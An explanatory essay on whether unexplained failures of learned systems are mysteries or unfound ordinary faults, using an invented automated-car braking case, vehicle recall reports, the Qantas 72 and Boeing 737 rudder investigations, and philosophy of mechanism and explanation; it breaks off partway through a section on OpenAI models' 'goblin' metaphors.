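# Unexplained failures of learned systems: mysteries, or unexplained cases of known mechanisms?

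## How a learned system fails, and what it means to look for the cause

A learned system gets at least part of its behaviour from training on data, whereas a conventional program gets all of it from instructions that a programmer wrote. Examples include image classifiers, the language models behind chatbots and much of the software in automated cars. These systems sometimes fail, meaning that they do not do what people require of them, and some of the failures stay unexplained. Some people call an unexplained failure a mystery, something about machine learning that defies explanation, while others take it for an ordinary fault whose cause nobody has found yet. It matters who is right, because an engineer can keep looking for the cause of a fault but can do little about a mystery except guard against it.

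In an invented case, an automated car is driving at 80 km/h along a straight country road on a clear afternoon. No other vehicle is in sight and nobody is on the roadside. The car brakes hard, drops to about 60 km/h within a second, then releases the brake and speeds up again. The safety driver, who sits behind the wheel ready to take over, writes a two-line report. That evening an engineer opens the logs and finds no error message, no sensor that dropped out and no component that ran late. The planning software issued a braking command and the brakes carried it out. The car drives the same road for weeks afterwards without braking like this again.

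The engineer cannot yet tell whether the failure is a mystery or an ordinary fault she hasn't found, because a clean log on the first evening is weak evidence either way. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar starting point at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which operates driverless haulage trucks. A typical ticket there records little more than that a truck stopped unexpectedly. People often write the ticket after the truck has stopped, so its timestamp can be several minutes late, while automated log analysis needs a window of a few seconds. The driving software's text log can also miss a fault that began in another subsystem, and several explanations often fit the symptoms at first.

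### How training sets behaviour

A conventional program for spotting obstacles would contain rules that somebody wrote, whereas a learned one contains a model. The model is a long calculation that turns the numbers that make up a camera image into other numbers, such as an obstacle's position and a confidence score for the detection. The result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

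Training sets the weights. In the most common form, people mark the right answer on many images. The training program runs the model on one of these images, compares the output with the marked answer and calculates a single number, the loss, that measures the difference. It then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have made the loss smaller, and moves the weight a little in that direction. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and *η* is a small step size that the engineers choose. After many repetitions, the loss is low on the training images. The engineers then usually freeze the weights and install the model.

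Nobody specifies what an obstacle looks like. The model can learn any regularity in the images that lowers the loss, whether or not it is a sensible one to use. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of models that mistake dogs in snow for wolves and fail to recognise cows on a beach. Certain animals are often photographed against the same backgrounds, so the models learned to rely on backgrounds that were a poor guide outside the training images.

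This is why a wrong answer often can't be traced to a faulty line of code. The code that runs the model is usually working as intended, multiplying and adding just as it does for a right answer. An engineer who steps through it will not find an instruction to treat a shadow as a wall. If the model has such a tendency, it comes from the combined effect of a great many weights, few of which mean anything on their own.

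According to *Planning for Mistakes*, most trained models are deterministic in use, so the same input produces the same mistake every time, and several models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. On a road, however, the same input rarely recurs, because the sun moves, the camera shakes, and no two frames have exactly the same pixel values. A braking event that happened only once may therefore come from a regular tendency rather than from chance.

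The learned part is not always at fault. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports a study in which Tang and colleagues sorted 235 bugs in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, into five categories. Bugs in the interface to particular car models made up 31.48% and bugs in planning and control 25.95%, with bugs in the neural network counted separately. These figures come from public code repositories and a chat forum. A broken interface is probably easier to notice and report than a detector that is slightly wrong, so the counts reflect what developers repair better than what goes wrong on the road. Still, they give an engineer investigating the braking case no statistical reason to suspect the neural network first.

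### What the components do and pass on

Most automated cars divide the work among components arranged in a pipeline. Perception turns sensor data into a list of surrounding objects, with their positions, sizes and speeds, and also reports the state of any traffic lights. Prediction estimates where each object is likely to go next. Planning uses this information, the map and the car's own position to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point. Control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, the design of a widely known open-source driving system, follows the same sequence but includes prediction in perception. In Apollo, another open-source system, each module runs as a separate program and publishes messages that other modules use as input.

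The messages matter for an investigation because they are the only information one component receives from another. In such a design, the planning component works from the object list and has no camera image to check it against. If the list contains an object that does not exist, the planning component treats it like any other object.

Which components are learned varies from system to system. According to Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the default design in the current release is rule-based, but many of its perception modules already contain trained models, and users can switch to a learned planner. Some newer designs replace the separate components with one network trained to turn sensor data into a trajectory. Autoware calls these designs difficult to debug, since the network contains only numbers and no explicit description of the scene for an engineer to inspect.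 The car in the invented case has the four separate components, so its engineer can at least read what passed between them.

What counts as a wrong output depends on the component. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that one can check perception against the facts, such as whether there was an object in the lane. One cannot check a prediction this way when it is made. It should reflect the range of plausible futures, and it is wrong if it leaves out a likely one. One can assess planning only for quality or against the driving policy that the designers wanted.

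A self-driving car can perceive its surroundings correctly and still crash. On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes how this can happen. Another vehicle edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the robotaxi's software may predict too confidently that the vehicle will keep going, and the path it plans from that prediction may leave no time to avoid a crash. Nothing in the report suggests that the software failed to detect the other vehicle.

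A wrong prediction can also make a car brake needlessly. In San Francisco in April 2024, a motorcycle came up fast behind a Zoox test vehicle and crossed from one side of the lane to the other. Zoox said its software "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard", and the motorcycle ran into the back of the car. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US road-safety regulator's inquiry into such events, lists four collisions to which Zoox vehicles contributed, three of which involved injuries.

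### Fault, error and failure

Engineers had terms for this sort of chain well before automated cars. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, hidden or visible to users, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years, and it becomes active when an input, called the activation pattern, makes it produce an error. Many errors never cause a failure, because the software overwrites the wrong value or never uses it.

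The chain repeats from component to component. When an error reaches the output of component A, A has failed. For component B, which depends on A, that failure is an external fault.

The braking case may have happened as follows, though the logs contain no evidence favouring this account over others. Suppose the perception model tends to mistake hard-edged shadows for solid objects. That tendency is the fault, and it is dormant until such a shadow appears. On the afternoon of the incident, a road sign's shadow falls across the lane, and perception adds a stationary object 45 metres ahead to its list. The false entry is the error. Perception sends it to planning, so perception has now failed, and planning has a fault at its input. Planning calculates the deceleration needed to stop in time. At 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, this is 22.2² / (2 × 45), about 5.5 metres per second squared,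 more than half the acceleration of gravity. The car brakes at that rate, and anyone in it would describe this braking as the failure. One second later the car has slowed to 60 km/h, the viewing angle has changed, the entry disappears from the list, and planning returns the car to normal speed.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima observe that a momentary error is usually harmless and that danger tends to come from a pattern of errors over time. In their example, a car whose detector misses an obstacle for one frame can make up for it by braking harder afterwards, but it can't make up for a long run of missed frames. A phantom object works in a similar way, and one that lasted a single frame might have caused a twitch that nobody reported.

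This explanation also accounts for the clean log. Avižienis and colleagues call an error detected if a message or signal indicates its presence, and latent otherwise. A false entry in the object list has the same format as a true one and sets off no alarm. Planning responded properly to the input it had. The log shows that the braking command came from planning, so the fault is unlikely to be in control. But the log is equally consistent with other explanations. Perception might have kept a car on its list some time after the car had turned off the road, or the map might have contained a stop line that does not exist.

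A fault is defined as an "adjudged or hypothesized" cause, so people settle on it by judgement after tracing the chain backwards. With a learned component, the tracing has no obvious end. One engineer may put the fault in the weights, another in the training images, which perhaps contained few shadows of that kind, and a third in the choice to rely on a camera. It is a further question whether any of these is a bug or simply a property of detectors like this one. There may also be more than one fault. Avižienis and colleagues write that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to have come from several coexisting faults.

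### Mechanism, trigger and earlier decision

People who look for "the root cause" may be looking for different things. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses the phrase for the component that induced a driving violation. Identifying that component shows where the failure arose, but not necessarily how. Seegers and colleagues built a set of language-model agents to analyse incidents and tested it on 12 past incidents whose fixes were already known. The faulty file was among the three top-ranked hypotheses in 10 of the 12. Two human experts then judged the accompanying explanations. One expert accepted an explanation in nine cases and the other in four, and in three cases the location was right but neither expert accepted any explanation. The sample is small and comes from a single company, but the gap between the experts suggests that people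 do not yet agree on what a good explanation has to contain.

Apart from the fault's location, a person looking for the cause may find a mechanism, a trigger or an earlier decision. The mechanism is the organised causal process that produces failures of one kind, and a description of it includes the conditions under which they occur. The trigger is the particular condition that set off the mechanism on one occasion. The earlier decision is the step in design, training or release that allowed the fault.

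Tesla once found the mechanism, the trigger and the earlier decision behind a failure in a day. It released a new firmware version on 23 October 2021, and by the next morning customers were reporting false collision warnings and emergency braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) explains that the two on-board chips lost communication with each other, which made the neural networks that process video on one of them run less consistently than they should. The networks then computed negative velocities for other vehicles, which could set off the brakes. The defect was in the communication between the chips, although the wrong numbers came from the networks. The trigger was a car waking from a standby mode in which one chip sleeps, and then having other vehicles around it. The earlier decision was to release the firmware, although the report does not explain how the disconnect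 got past testing. By the evening of 24 October, engineers could reproduce the fault at will.

Another Tesla case, much closer to the invented one, went differently. In February 2022 the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into "phantom braking" in some 695,000 cars, which it closed in June 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a typical complaint in which a car on cruise control at highway speed loses 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver sees no vehicle ahead to explain it. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Shadows are therefore a possible trigger, but complaints don't show how often cars drove over shadows without braking. The earlier decision may have been Tesla's move in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, since some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with it. But complaints also rose around recalls and press coverage,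 so their timing is weak evidence. The report gives no mechanism, though Tesla's engineers may know it. They released two firmware updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, and added that this did not mean it had found no defect exists.

Sometimes the public record identifies only what triggered a failure. In June 2026 a Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, then braked hard while trying to steer away. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) states that the software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. It mentions more than two weeks of work on the root cause and an update in July, but doesn't describe what in the software was responsible. Zoox had found no similar events.

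In the braking case, too, the engineer can find a mechanism without finding the trigger. Suppose she tests the perception model on a thousand images with hard-edged shadows, and it reports phantom objects in thirty of them. She now has at least the outline of a mechanism, but she still doesn't know what triggered the braking, because the road that afternoon also had a patch of fresh tar, the sun was low, and a feature can be in the image without being what the model responded to.

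Or suppose she reruns the recording with the sign's shadow edited out and the phantom object disappears, while editing out the tar makes no difference. That is good evidence that the shadow triggered the failure. But it doesn't explain why the model responded to this shadow when it had passed hundreds of others without trouble, so she can't predict which shadow will trigger the failure next.

Alternatively, she may find only the earlier decision. The team's records show that in the spring, to miss fewer pedestrians, they lowered the perception system's confidence threshold for reporting an object from 0.6 to 0.4. Avižienis and colleagues class such trade-offs as deliberate, non-malicious faults, and note that people often recognise them as faults only after a failure. The lower threshold lets through more false objects of every sort, so it may well have let this one through. Raising it again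 might stop the braking, but the system would miss more pedestrians, and the team would still not know what the car had braked for.

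## Four ways a failure can lack an explanation

Suppose a month has passed and the engineer still can't say why the car braked. If she writes "unexplained" in her report, she could mean any of four situations, which call for different responses. The failure is an open case if she has a shortlist of ordinary explanations and can't yet choose between them. It is an unrecoverable case if somebody has deleted the recording that would have let her choose. It is an anomaly if her evidence contradicts every explanation on the list, and an inexplicable failure if nobody could explain it even with all the evidence. Only anomalies and inexplicable failures can reasonably be called mysteries, but all four look much alike to someone who has run out of ideas.

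### Open and unrecoverable cases

A failure is an open case when several known mechanisms could account for it and nobody has shown which one did. To classify the braking case this way, the engineer has to name candidate mechanisms and check that each fits her evidence, not just suspect that something ordinary went wrong. So far her candidates are the mistaken shadow, the car that had already turned off, and the stop line that exists only on the map.

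Each candidate would leave different evidence in the messages between components. If a shadow was responsible, the object list should contain a stationary object that appears suddenly. If it was a car that had since turned off, the list would show it moving and then slowing. If it was a false stop line, the list could be empty, and the reason for stopping would be in the map. If the messages were saved, she can probably identify the cause in an afternoon.

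Bayes' rule expresses the same point in terms of probability. If *A* and *B* are two candidate mechanisms, a piece of evidence *E* multiplies the odds of *A* against *B* by P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*), which is how much more likely the evidence would be under *A* than under *B*. The log from the first evening gives a ratio of about 1, because all three candidates would make planning issue a braking command. An object that appears from nowhere might be fifty times as likely under the shadow explanation as under the stop-line explanation. The case stays open as long as her evidence gives ratios near 1 and she could still obtain evidence that doesn't.

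Suppose the car overwrites its object lists and camera images after 48 hours unless someone flags the event, and nobody flagged it. The case is now unrecoverable, although the candidate explanations are the same ordinary ones as before. To call a case unrecoverable, the engineer should be able to name the missing record and show that it is gone, because the case is still open if the record just hasn't been found yet.

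A cause that investigators call unrecoverable can still be found later. A copy of the data may turn up on another server, someone may learn to extract more from a surviving record, or the same failure may happen again in a car with better logging. Calling a cause unrecoverable is therefore partly a prediction that it won't be found, and investigators have been wrong about this before.

### Anomalies

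A failure is an anomaly when its evidence conflicts with every known mechanism that people have considered. P(*E* | *M*) is then very small for every mechanism *M* on the list, so even the best one explains the evidence poorly. The braking case would qualify if the saved object list were empty, the map had no stop line, and the planning software didn't brake when the engineer reran it on the recorded inputs. All her candidate mechanisms give the planning component an input that would make it brake, and the records would contain no such input.

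Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, drew a similar distinction in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He described most scientific work as solving puzzles. A puzzle is a question that the accepted theory should be able to answer, so when a scientist fails to solve one, colleagues blame the scientist and keep the theory. An anomaly is a result that contradicts what the theory led scientists to expect. An open case is close to a puzzle, since the engineer assumes that a mechanism she already knows will explain it.

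Kuhn also pointed out that scientists rarely drop a theory over one anomaly, and that they are often right not to. For about sixty years, calculations from Newton's laws gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics rather than the law.

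An engineer with an apparent anomaly should likewise suspect her evidence first. If the clocks on two of the car's computers disagree by a second, she may have been reading the wrong part of the object list. If the records hold up, she should suspect that her list of mechanisms is incomplete. Evidence that conflicts with three candidates on a whiteboard makes a weak anomaly. The case is stronger if people who know each component well have drawn up a long list and nothing on it fits. A failure stops being an anomaly when a record proves false, when someone thinks of a known mechanism that fits, or when someone discovers a new mechanism. Only in the last case has anyone learned of a new way for such systems to fail.

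### Inexplicable failures

The idea that people could never explain some things comes mostly from the philosophy of mind. Marzęda (2021), in *Are There Unanswerable Questions?*, reviews the main versions. The linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which people can approach with concepts they understand moderately well, from mysteries, which remain as obscure as when they were first stated. His examples of mysteries include what causes human behaviour and how people use language creatively. For the philosopher Colin McGinn, a mystery is a natural question about something real whose answer lies beyond the capacities of a certain kind of being. Philosophers call this limit cognitive closure. A dog cannot grasp multiplication, and McGinn thinks humans similarly cannot grasp the relation between mind and body.

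Chomsky supports the general idea with an argument from biology. Humans are organisms, and every organism has limited capacities, so human understanding has limits too. Marzęda replies that this proves only that limits exist, not that any particular question lies beyond them. Likewise, the limits of human understanding give us no reason to think that humans can't understand why this car braked.

One of the mysteries Marzęda offers is what happened when the first Cro-Magnon human met a Neanderthal. Under the grades used here, that case is unrecoverable, because a bystander could have described the meeting and only a record of it is missing. An inexplicable failure would remain unexplained even with a complete record.

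His main complaint is that people in this debate use "explanation" to mean either a complete solution, like a correct proof of a theorem, or a theory that meets the usual scientific standards. The ambiguity matters for learned systems because someone who insists on an account of what every weight contributed could call almost any mistake by a large image classifier inexplicable. By the usual scientific standards, reliance on snowy backgrounds is a good explanation for why a model mistakes dogs for wolves, and an engineer can test it by changing the background.

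It is hard to say what evidence would put a failure in this grade. It would take an argument that people cannot reach the explanation, and whether any such argument succeeds for learned systems is a separate question. A long, unsuccessful investigation isn't enough, because investigators would also fail if they lacked just one crucial record or idea. Removing a failure from the grade is much easier, since it takes only one good explanation.

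### Surprise is something else

People often call a failure mysterious when they only mean that they didn't expect it. A failure is surprising if it seemed unlikely beforehand, but people may still be able to establish its cause afterwards. Tesla's engineers presumably didn't expect their October 2021 firmware to set off the brakes, yet they traced the cause within a day. People can also expect a failure and still be unable to explain it.

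A failure can also be expected but unexplained. If an image classifier gets 5% of its test images wrong and handles 10,000 similar images a month, its owners should expect about 500 mistakes, though they may be unable to explain any of them. Nobody writes incident reports about these mistakes, but an engineer will spend a month investigating one odd braking event, which may then become known as a mystery. The failures that people call mysteries are therefore selected partly for being unexpected.

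### Mysterious to whom?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, denies that anything is mysterious in itself. In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, he argues that ignorance about a phenomenon is a fact about a person's state of mind, and that "mystery is a property of questions, not answers". His example is vitalism, the theory that living matter moves because it contains a special vital force. A vital force was compatible with any observation, so nobody could use it to predict anything. He thinks people who accepted it felt they had an answer and stopped looking.

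This seems right but incomplete. The car braked through some sequence of physical steps, none of which was mysterious in itself. But if that were enough to settle the question, it would make no sense to ask whether some failures are mysteries, because the answer would be no by definition.

The question still makes sense because a property can depend on a person and still be real. A shelf can be too high only relative to someone, such as a child or everyone in the house, but anyone with a tape measure can check whether it is. Likewise, one engineer may be unable to explain a failure on one evening, which is of little interest to anyone else, or nobody may be able to explain it. People who call a mystery "genuine" mean that it puzzles more than one person.

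Calling a failure a mystery can reasonably mean either of two things. It may mean that someone with all the evidence and every mechanism known at the time still couldn't explain the failure. Such a failure is an anomaly, and the claim needs a date because the list of known mechanisms grows. Or it may mean that no human could ever explain the failure, which makes it an inexplicable failure. Yudkowsky's point rules out neither, since both are claims about what people know or could know.

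One of Yudkowsky's examples fits the dated reading rather well. He mocks Lord Kelvin for placing the influence of life on matter "infinitely beyond" science, but the sentence he quotes continues "any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on", which limits the claim to the science of Kelvin's time. Kelvin may have been right that nobody could then explain how an animal moves its limbs, even though a vital force was a bad explanation.

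Yudkowsky's argument does rule out using the mystery as the explanation. If an engineer writes that the car braked because neural networks are unpredictable, that explanation would fit equally well if the car had sped up. Even the name of a known mechanism can be empty in this way.

The best available knowledge must also include what companies keep private. An outsider can truthfully say that Tesla's phantom braking has no public explanation, but calling it a genuine mystery would also be a claim about what Tesla's engineers know.

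### Qantas flight 72

Air accident investigators publish their reasoning in unusual detail, often more than once per case, so readers can follow a failure from one grade to the next. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly pitched down, throwing almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The aircraft's computers ran conventional software, with nothing learned from data.

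*In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) describes how false sensor data led an aircraft's flight computers to push its nose down. Three units on the aircraft measured, among other things, the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. One unit began sending false values in short spikes, and it marked the false angles of attack as valid. The flight computers normally averaged the angles from units 1 and 2, but if either differed too much from the other two readings, they held an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This protected against a single spike but not against several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so a false angle got through and the computers pushed the nose down. This had happened only once in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft.

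Many of the unit's spikes arose when its processor attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, so an altitude could go out as an angle of attack. The ATSB couldn't determine exactly how the processor did this or what triggered it. It judged a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference all unlikely. The remaining candidate was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip, but there was too little evidence to confirm it or rule it out.

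In November 2008, five weeks after the accident, neither the pitch-down nor the spikes had been explained. Investigators had found little beyond two spikes in the angle-of-attack data that appeared to coincide with the two times the nose dropped. By March 2009 they had established that the flight computers had failed to filter out some of the spikes. This explained the pitch-down, at least in outline, but not the spikes themselves. That November, CAPA's *ATSB releases second report into Qantas A330-303 in-flight upset* (2009) noted that the investigators had yet to find a reason for the false data. Airbus was already changing the flight software.

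By the final report in December 2011, the pitch-down was fully explained. The processor's mislabelling is best graded as an open case, because it probably depended on a hardware weakness that laboratory tests might still expose. The trigger on that flight looks unrecoverable, because the unit worked normally after a restart and, if a particle did strike it, the evidence has very likely gone. A particle strike would fit what the investigators found, so the trigger is not an anomaly.

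So the same accident had different grades at once, depending on the question asked about it. This agrees with Yudkowsky's view that mystery belongs to questions. It also affected what each company could redesign. Airbus could change how its software handled the spikes without knowing what had caused them, and the ATSB was satisfied that the same type of accident would not happen again. But without knowing the exact mechanism, the maker of the measuring unit had little scope to redesign it, so it improved the unit's ability to detect the fault instead.

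### The Boeing 737 rudder accidents

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, rolled to the right on its approach to Colorado Springs and dived into the ground, killing all 25 people on board. After 21 months of work, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that it could not find conclusive evidence to explain the crash. Its two main candidates were a fault in the flight controls, probably in the rudder (the movable panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right), and a rotor, a horizontal tube of spinning air that can form when strong wind crosses mountains.

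Neither explanation fitted well. The faults that investigators had found in the rudder system could have moved the rudder by 5.5 degrees at most, which the pilots could easily have countered. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *U.S. Report* (1993), which summarises the original findings, a rotor would have had to be ten times worse than any previously documented. Because air pressure drops inside a rotor, it should also have affected the recorded altitude, but the record showed no such effect. The Board still thought a severe rotor was the more likely of the two.

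In December 1992 the case was therefore close to an anomaly. "Open" is still the better grade, because too little was known about rotors to rule one out, and the Board accepted that it might have missed a mechanical fault. "Unrecoverable" was also defensible, because the flight recorder had stored only five quantities, rudder position was not one of them, and impact and fire had destroyed much of the other evidence.

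On 8 September 1994 another 737, USAir flight 427, crashed near Pittsburgh and killed all 132 people on board. Its recorder stored 11 quantities, still too few to establish the cause. In June 1996 the pilots of a third 737, Eastwind Airlines flight 517, lost control for a time but landed safely, so investigators could ask them what they had felt. They said the captain had pushed hard on a pedal while the aircraft went the other way.

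In March 1999, the NTSB blamed the crash of USAir 427 on the hydraulic valve that controls the rudder, and judged that the valve had most likely failed the same way on all three flights. The valve has two slides, one inside the other, which direct hydraulic fluid to move the rudder left or right. If the outer slide jams against the housing, the inner one is meant to compensate. Tests showed that a hard push on the pedal could instead drive the inner slide too far and send the fluid the wrong way. The rudder then moves opposite to the pedal, and pushing harder doesn't help.

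USAir 427 was unexplained from 1994 until that announcement, which gave the same explanation for United 585. The NTSB didn't formally amend its report on United 585 until March 2001. The amended report, *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (2001), describes a computer simulation of the rudder reversal that matched the flight's recorded heading to within one degree.

That match is weak evidence, because Boeing's simulation of a rotor also fitted the heading data, and so did a simulation in which the pilots steered into the ground. The Board therefore had to rely on other evidence to distinguish between the explanations. Boeing's rotor had to spin at about 1.8 radians per second, while the strongest documented near Colorado Springs reached about 0.05. The aircraft would also have had to stay inside the rotor for eight seconds, yet the recorder showed none of the expected pressure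 changes. The Board found no sign that the pilots would have steered into the ground when simple corrections could have saved them.

The valves bore no obvious marks of a jam. The NTSB showed that a valve with tight clearances could jam without leaving any, though only at temperature differences that an airliner wouldn't normally encounter. Dirt in the hydraulic fluid might have made a jam possible at smaller differences. Boeing objected to this kind of reasoning. AVweb's *USAir 427* quotes the company's position that a theory can become the probable cause only with "conclusive" and "decisive" evidence, a standard that would leave both accidents without a probable cause.

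The disagreement is about how strong the evidence must be before a case is no longer graded open, which the grade's definition doesn't specify. The Board's lower standard seems more reasonable here. The rival explanation for flight 585 required a rotor about 36 times stronger than any on record in the area, and a reversing rudder also fitted what the Eastwind pilots remembered. Boeing redesigned the valve in any case. But the Board itself described its explanation as "most likely", which is a weaker claim than the Qantas investigators could make about the flight computers.

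The history of flight 585 also shows how much a grade depends on the list of candidates. In July 1992, five months before the original report, a pilot checking the rudder of a different 737 on the ground noticed it behaving abnormally. Investigators traced this to the same type of valve. They found that the outer slide could stick to the inner one and travel too far, and that in some valves this could reverse the rudder. The valve from flight 585 was the right part to examine, but they tested it for the wrong kind of jam and found that its dimensions ruled out a reversal of that kind.

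Undetermined causes are rare in this field. In 2001 the NTSB revised its finding on flight 585 to give a cause. Until then, the crash had been one of only four accidents to transport-category aircraft in the agency's 34-year history for which it couldn't determine one. The other three dated from 1969, 1970 and 1974. Still, nobody is likely to find out what jammed the slide on flight 585 that morning. Tight clearances might have contributed, but the crash had damaged the valve too badly for anyone to measure them.

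## When a known mechanism explains a failure and when it only names it

In 1992 the NTSB suspected that a fault in the flight controls had caused the crash of United 585, a Boeing 737. The suspicion was probably right, but nobody could have used it to work out which other 737s were in danger or which part to replace. The NTSB's 1999 account of how a jammed valve could reverse the rudder identified a particular part for Boeing to redesign.

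People who investigate learned systems can stop at the 1992 stage without noticing. If the engineer in the braking case writes "distribution shift" in her report, she will probably be right but may not have explained the failure.

### What an explanation has to deliver

An explanation by mechanism should let an engineer say which inputs make the system fail, how often it fails on them, which similar inputs don't make it fail, and what change would stop the failure.

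Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their examples come from biology. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include cells and molecules, and the activities include diffusing and binding. In a diagram of a mechanism such as A → B → C, each arrow represents an activity, and an arrow whose activity can't be specified is a gap in the explanation.

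The shadow explanation for the braking has such a gap. It says that a shadow produces a phantom object, which then triggers the braking. The engineer can explain the second step, because she can read the planning code and calculate the deceleration. She can't explain the first, and only knows that when the input contains a shadow, the output sometimes contains a phantom object.

For Machamer and colleagues, a mechanism is regular if it works "always or for the most part" in the same way under the same conditions. Taken strictly, this would exclude many failures of learned systems. A perception model that reports phantom objects in thirty of a thousand images with hard-edged shadows fails too rarely to qualify. The engineer can look for further conditions that separate the thirty images from the rest. Until she finds them, she has to state a failure rate and compare it with the rate for images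 without shadows. If that is also thirty in a thousand, the shadows don't explain the failures. If it is one in a thousand, images with shadows are thirty times as likely to produce a phantom object, although most of them still don't.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argued that to explain something is to show how it would have been different if something else had been different. Roughly, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that affects Y only through X. Driving the same road on an overcast day removes the shadow, but the clouds also alter the camera's exposure and the look of the tar, so it isn't an intervention on the shadow. Editing the shadow out of the recording comes closer, provided the editing doesn't remove something else the model responds to.

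Few explanations are complete at first. Writing about historians in 1942, Carl Hempel called an incomplete explanation an "explanation sketch". A sketch roughly indicates the relevant laws and conditions, and later research has to fill it out. Hempel thought a sketch was acceptable if it pointed to research that might confirm or refute it. He contrasted sketches with pseudo-explanations, such as an appeal to someone's mission in history, which give researchers nothing to look for.

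A detailed explanation can still be wrong. Philosophers of science distinguish an account of how something could have happened from an account of how it did. The story of the road sign's shadow covers every step of the braking, with speeds and distances, but it only describes how the car could have come to brake, and more detail won't change that. The engineer needs evidence that favours the shadow over the rival explanations, the car that had turned off and the false stop line. The ATSB needed the same kind of evidence to attribute the failure on Qantas flight 72 to a particle strike. Temperature zero is meant to make language models always choose the most likely next word, yet their answers still vary. The usual explanation for this was detailed and plausible but mistaken.

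The philosophers' definitions don't settle how much a person must know for an explanation to be good enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, supporters of the mechanistic approach have generally not tried to state necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objects that the approach puts too few constraints on what counts as an explanation. An engineer therefore can't show that an explanation is good just by listing entities and activities. The three practical questions are a better check because she can test her answers.

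### Labels that fit every failure

Yudkowsky borrows a joke from Molière in which a physician explains that a sleeping drug works because it contains a "dormitive potency". The phrase only repeats that the drug makes people sleep. People can use "distribution shift", "hallucination" and "emergent behaviour" in the same way, though each term can also start a proper explanation.

Distribution shift, a statistical difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, often causes failures. But no two road scenes are identical, so it is possible to find some difference between the training images and almost any new image, including those the model handled well. Without further detail, distribution shift doesn't explain why the car braked in this case and not during thousands of uneventful kilometres.

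To explain the braking this way, the engineer would have to name the feature that differed, such as long shadows from a low sun, and show that few training images contained it. She would then compare the rate of phantom objects with and without such shadows, and retrain the model on more images with them. As a control, she should retrain another copy on the same number of extra images without shadows. If that copy improved just as much, the shortage of shadows wasn't the reason.

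A language model hallucinates when it presents something false or invented as fact. The word describes the output, whatever the cause. A model may give a wrong date of birth for reasons that call for different remedies: the right date never appeared in its training text, a user supplied a document with an error, or training rewarded confident guesses over admitting ignorance.

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked five language models for the birthdays of public figures. All five did much better when the name was a likely piece of text than when it was an unlikely one. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so a model must have learned it in training. Unlike the label "hallucination" alone, this explanation implies that wrong birthdays should be most common for obscure people and that supplying a reliable biography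 should prevent most of them.

Some people use "emergent behaviour" for an ability that appears once models reach a certain size, and others use it for anything a system does that nobody deliberately designed. In the second sense, almost everything a learned system does is emergent, including what it does well, so calling a failure emergent doesn't explain it. To explain the behaviour, a researcher would have to identify when in training it appeared and what in the data or rewards favoured it. The researcher should also be able to predict that removing that influence will make the behaviour disappear, or at least become rarer.

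### OpenAI's goblins

From late 2025, OpenAI's language models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the pattern. This was a failure because nobody had asked for the creatures and they appeared more and more often. It was a mild one, since nothing broke and a single "little goblin" in an answer can be charming.

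OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company was checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. At this point OpenAI had measured the habit but hadn't explained it. The rise coincided with the release of a new model, but that model differed from the old one in many ways.

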